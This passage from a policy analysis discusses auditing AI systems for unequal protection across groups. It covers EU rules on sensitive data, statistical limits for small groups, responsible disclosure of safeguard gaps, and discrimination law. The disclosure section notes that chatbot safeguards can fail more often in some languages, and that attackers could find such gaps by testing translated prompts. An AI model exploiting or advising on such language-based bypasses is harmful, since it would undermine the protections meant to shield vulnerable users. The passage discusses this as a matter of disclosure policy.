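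### Collecting sensitive data for an audit

To compare protection across groups, an auditor has to know which group each user belongs to. EU data protection law treats some of the relevant traits, such as ethnic origin and health, as special categories of data that companies may process only in limited circumstances. Collecting this data also creates a risk, since a leaked list of users by religion or ethnic origin could do more harm than the bias the audit was meant to find.

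Article 4a, which the July 2026 amendments added to the AI Act, permits the use of such data to detect and correct bias. It extends the earlier version, which covered only providers of high-risk systems, to companies that use those systems and to other AI systems and models. The Commission had wanted a looser test, but the legislators restored the requirement that the processing be strictly necessary, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The EU's data protection authorities had also asked for that requirement, the National Law Review reports.

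Article 4a sets demanding conditions. A company must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. It must secure the data and delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. No other party may have access to the data, which, read literally, excludes an outside auditor. The company could get round this by running the auditor's test itself and handing over only the totals for each group. The article doesn't say whether unequal resistance to attack counts as bias, although a gap that leads to discrimination or endangers people's safety seems to fit its wording.

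Many audits don't need this permission. Language, sex and age aren't special categories, and testers can write prompts in Swahili without knowing anything about users. For traits such as skin tone, a company can recruit volunteers who give explicit consent, as in the US government's study of remote identity checks. The company then doesn't have to label its whole customer base by race, although volunteers may differ from real users.

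### Groups too small to test

Some groups will never have 450 cases to test. If a group has only 50, and its measured error rate is 10%, the same as that of a very large comparison group, the test can't rule out a true error rate up to about 7 points higher. If a law required every group to pass a strict test, no system could be approved for these small groups, but exempting them would leave them out of the audit.

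A workable rule would require the company to test every group it can, publish the margin of error and state which groups it couldn't assess. The company could also collect more cases over time. The shortage of cases is less severe in tests of language models, because native speakers can write new prompts. This costs money, but a large developer can't plausibly argue that a language with millions of speakers is too small to test.

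### Showing attackers where to aim

Attackers can learn which language to use from a table showing that a chatbot's safeguards fail most often in Zulu. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping sensitive test items private while publishing methods and aggregate results. It also warns that using translators and annotation services creates more places where dangerous material could leak.

Publishing a gap helps attackers less if they could easily find it themselves. Trying 100 prompts in each of ten languages takes only 1,000 requests and a translation program, so keeping a chatbot's weakest language secret gives little protection. Attackers gain much more from learning which customers are easiest to impersonate in a bank's identity check, because each attempt takes preparation and may alert the bank. The case for secrecy is also stronger when a gap could give attackers help with weapons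 than when it could only produce insults.

Companies could give regulators the full results immediately and publish them after fixing the problem or after a set delay, as software companies often do with security flaws. In the meantime, they could publish the result for the least protected group without naming the group. But keeping the results secret permanently would leave people unaware that they are at risk and put less pressure on the company to fix the problem.

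### Treating groups differently

Under EU and UK discrimination law, a neutral rule that puts an ethnic group or one sex at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Preventing attacks is clearly a legitimate aim, so a dispute would probably depend on whether the company could have used a less unequal defence. A company that has never measured its errors by group would find that question hard to answer.

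Such claims can succeed even when nobody intended to discriminate, as happened with job adverts on Facebook. Napolitano recounts that in France the platform showed adverts for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and those for mechanics 6% of the time, although the advertisers hadn't targeted either sex. After an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, Dutch and French equality authorities found in 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job adverts was discriminatory. Meta rejected the French decision, arguing that its algorithm only looks for interested people.

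Correcting a gap by treating people differently can be unlawful. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A separate fraud threshold for each ethnic group could face similar objections under other laws. In April 2025, the US president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects alone, although an executive order can't repeal the statutes behind those cases.

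These objections apply much more to some remedies than to others. Measuring error rates by group doesn't change how a system treats anybody. Adding training examples in a neglected dialect doesn't hold groups to different rules, if the company then uses the same model and threshold for everyone. A minimum level of protection for all groups is easier to defend than a separate threshold by race or sex. Thresholds by language fall in between, because language isn't always a protected trait but can be a proxy for ethnic origin.
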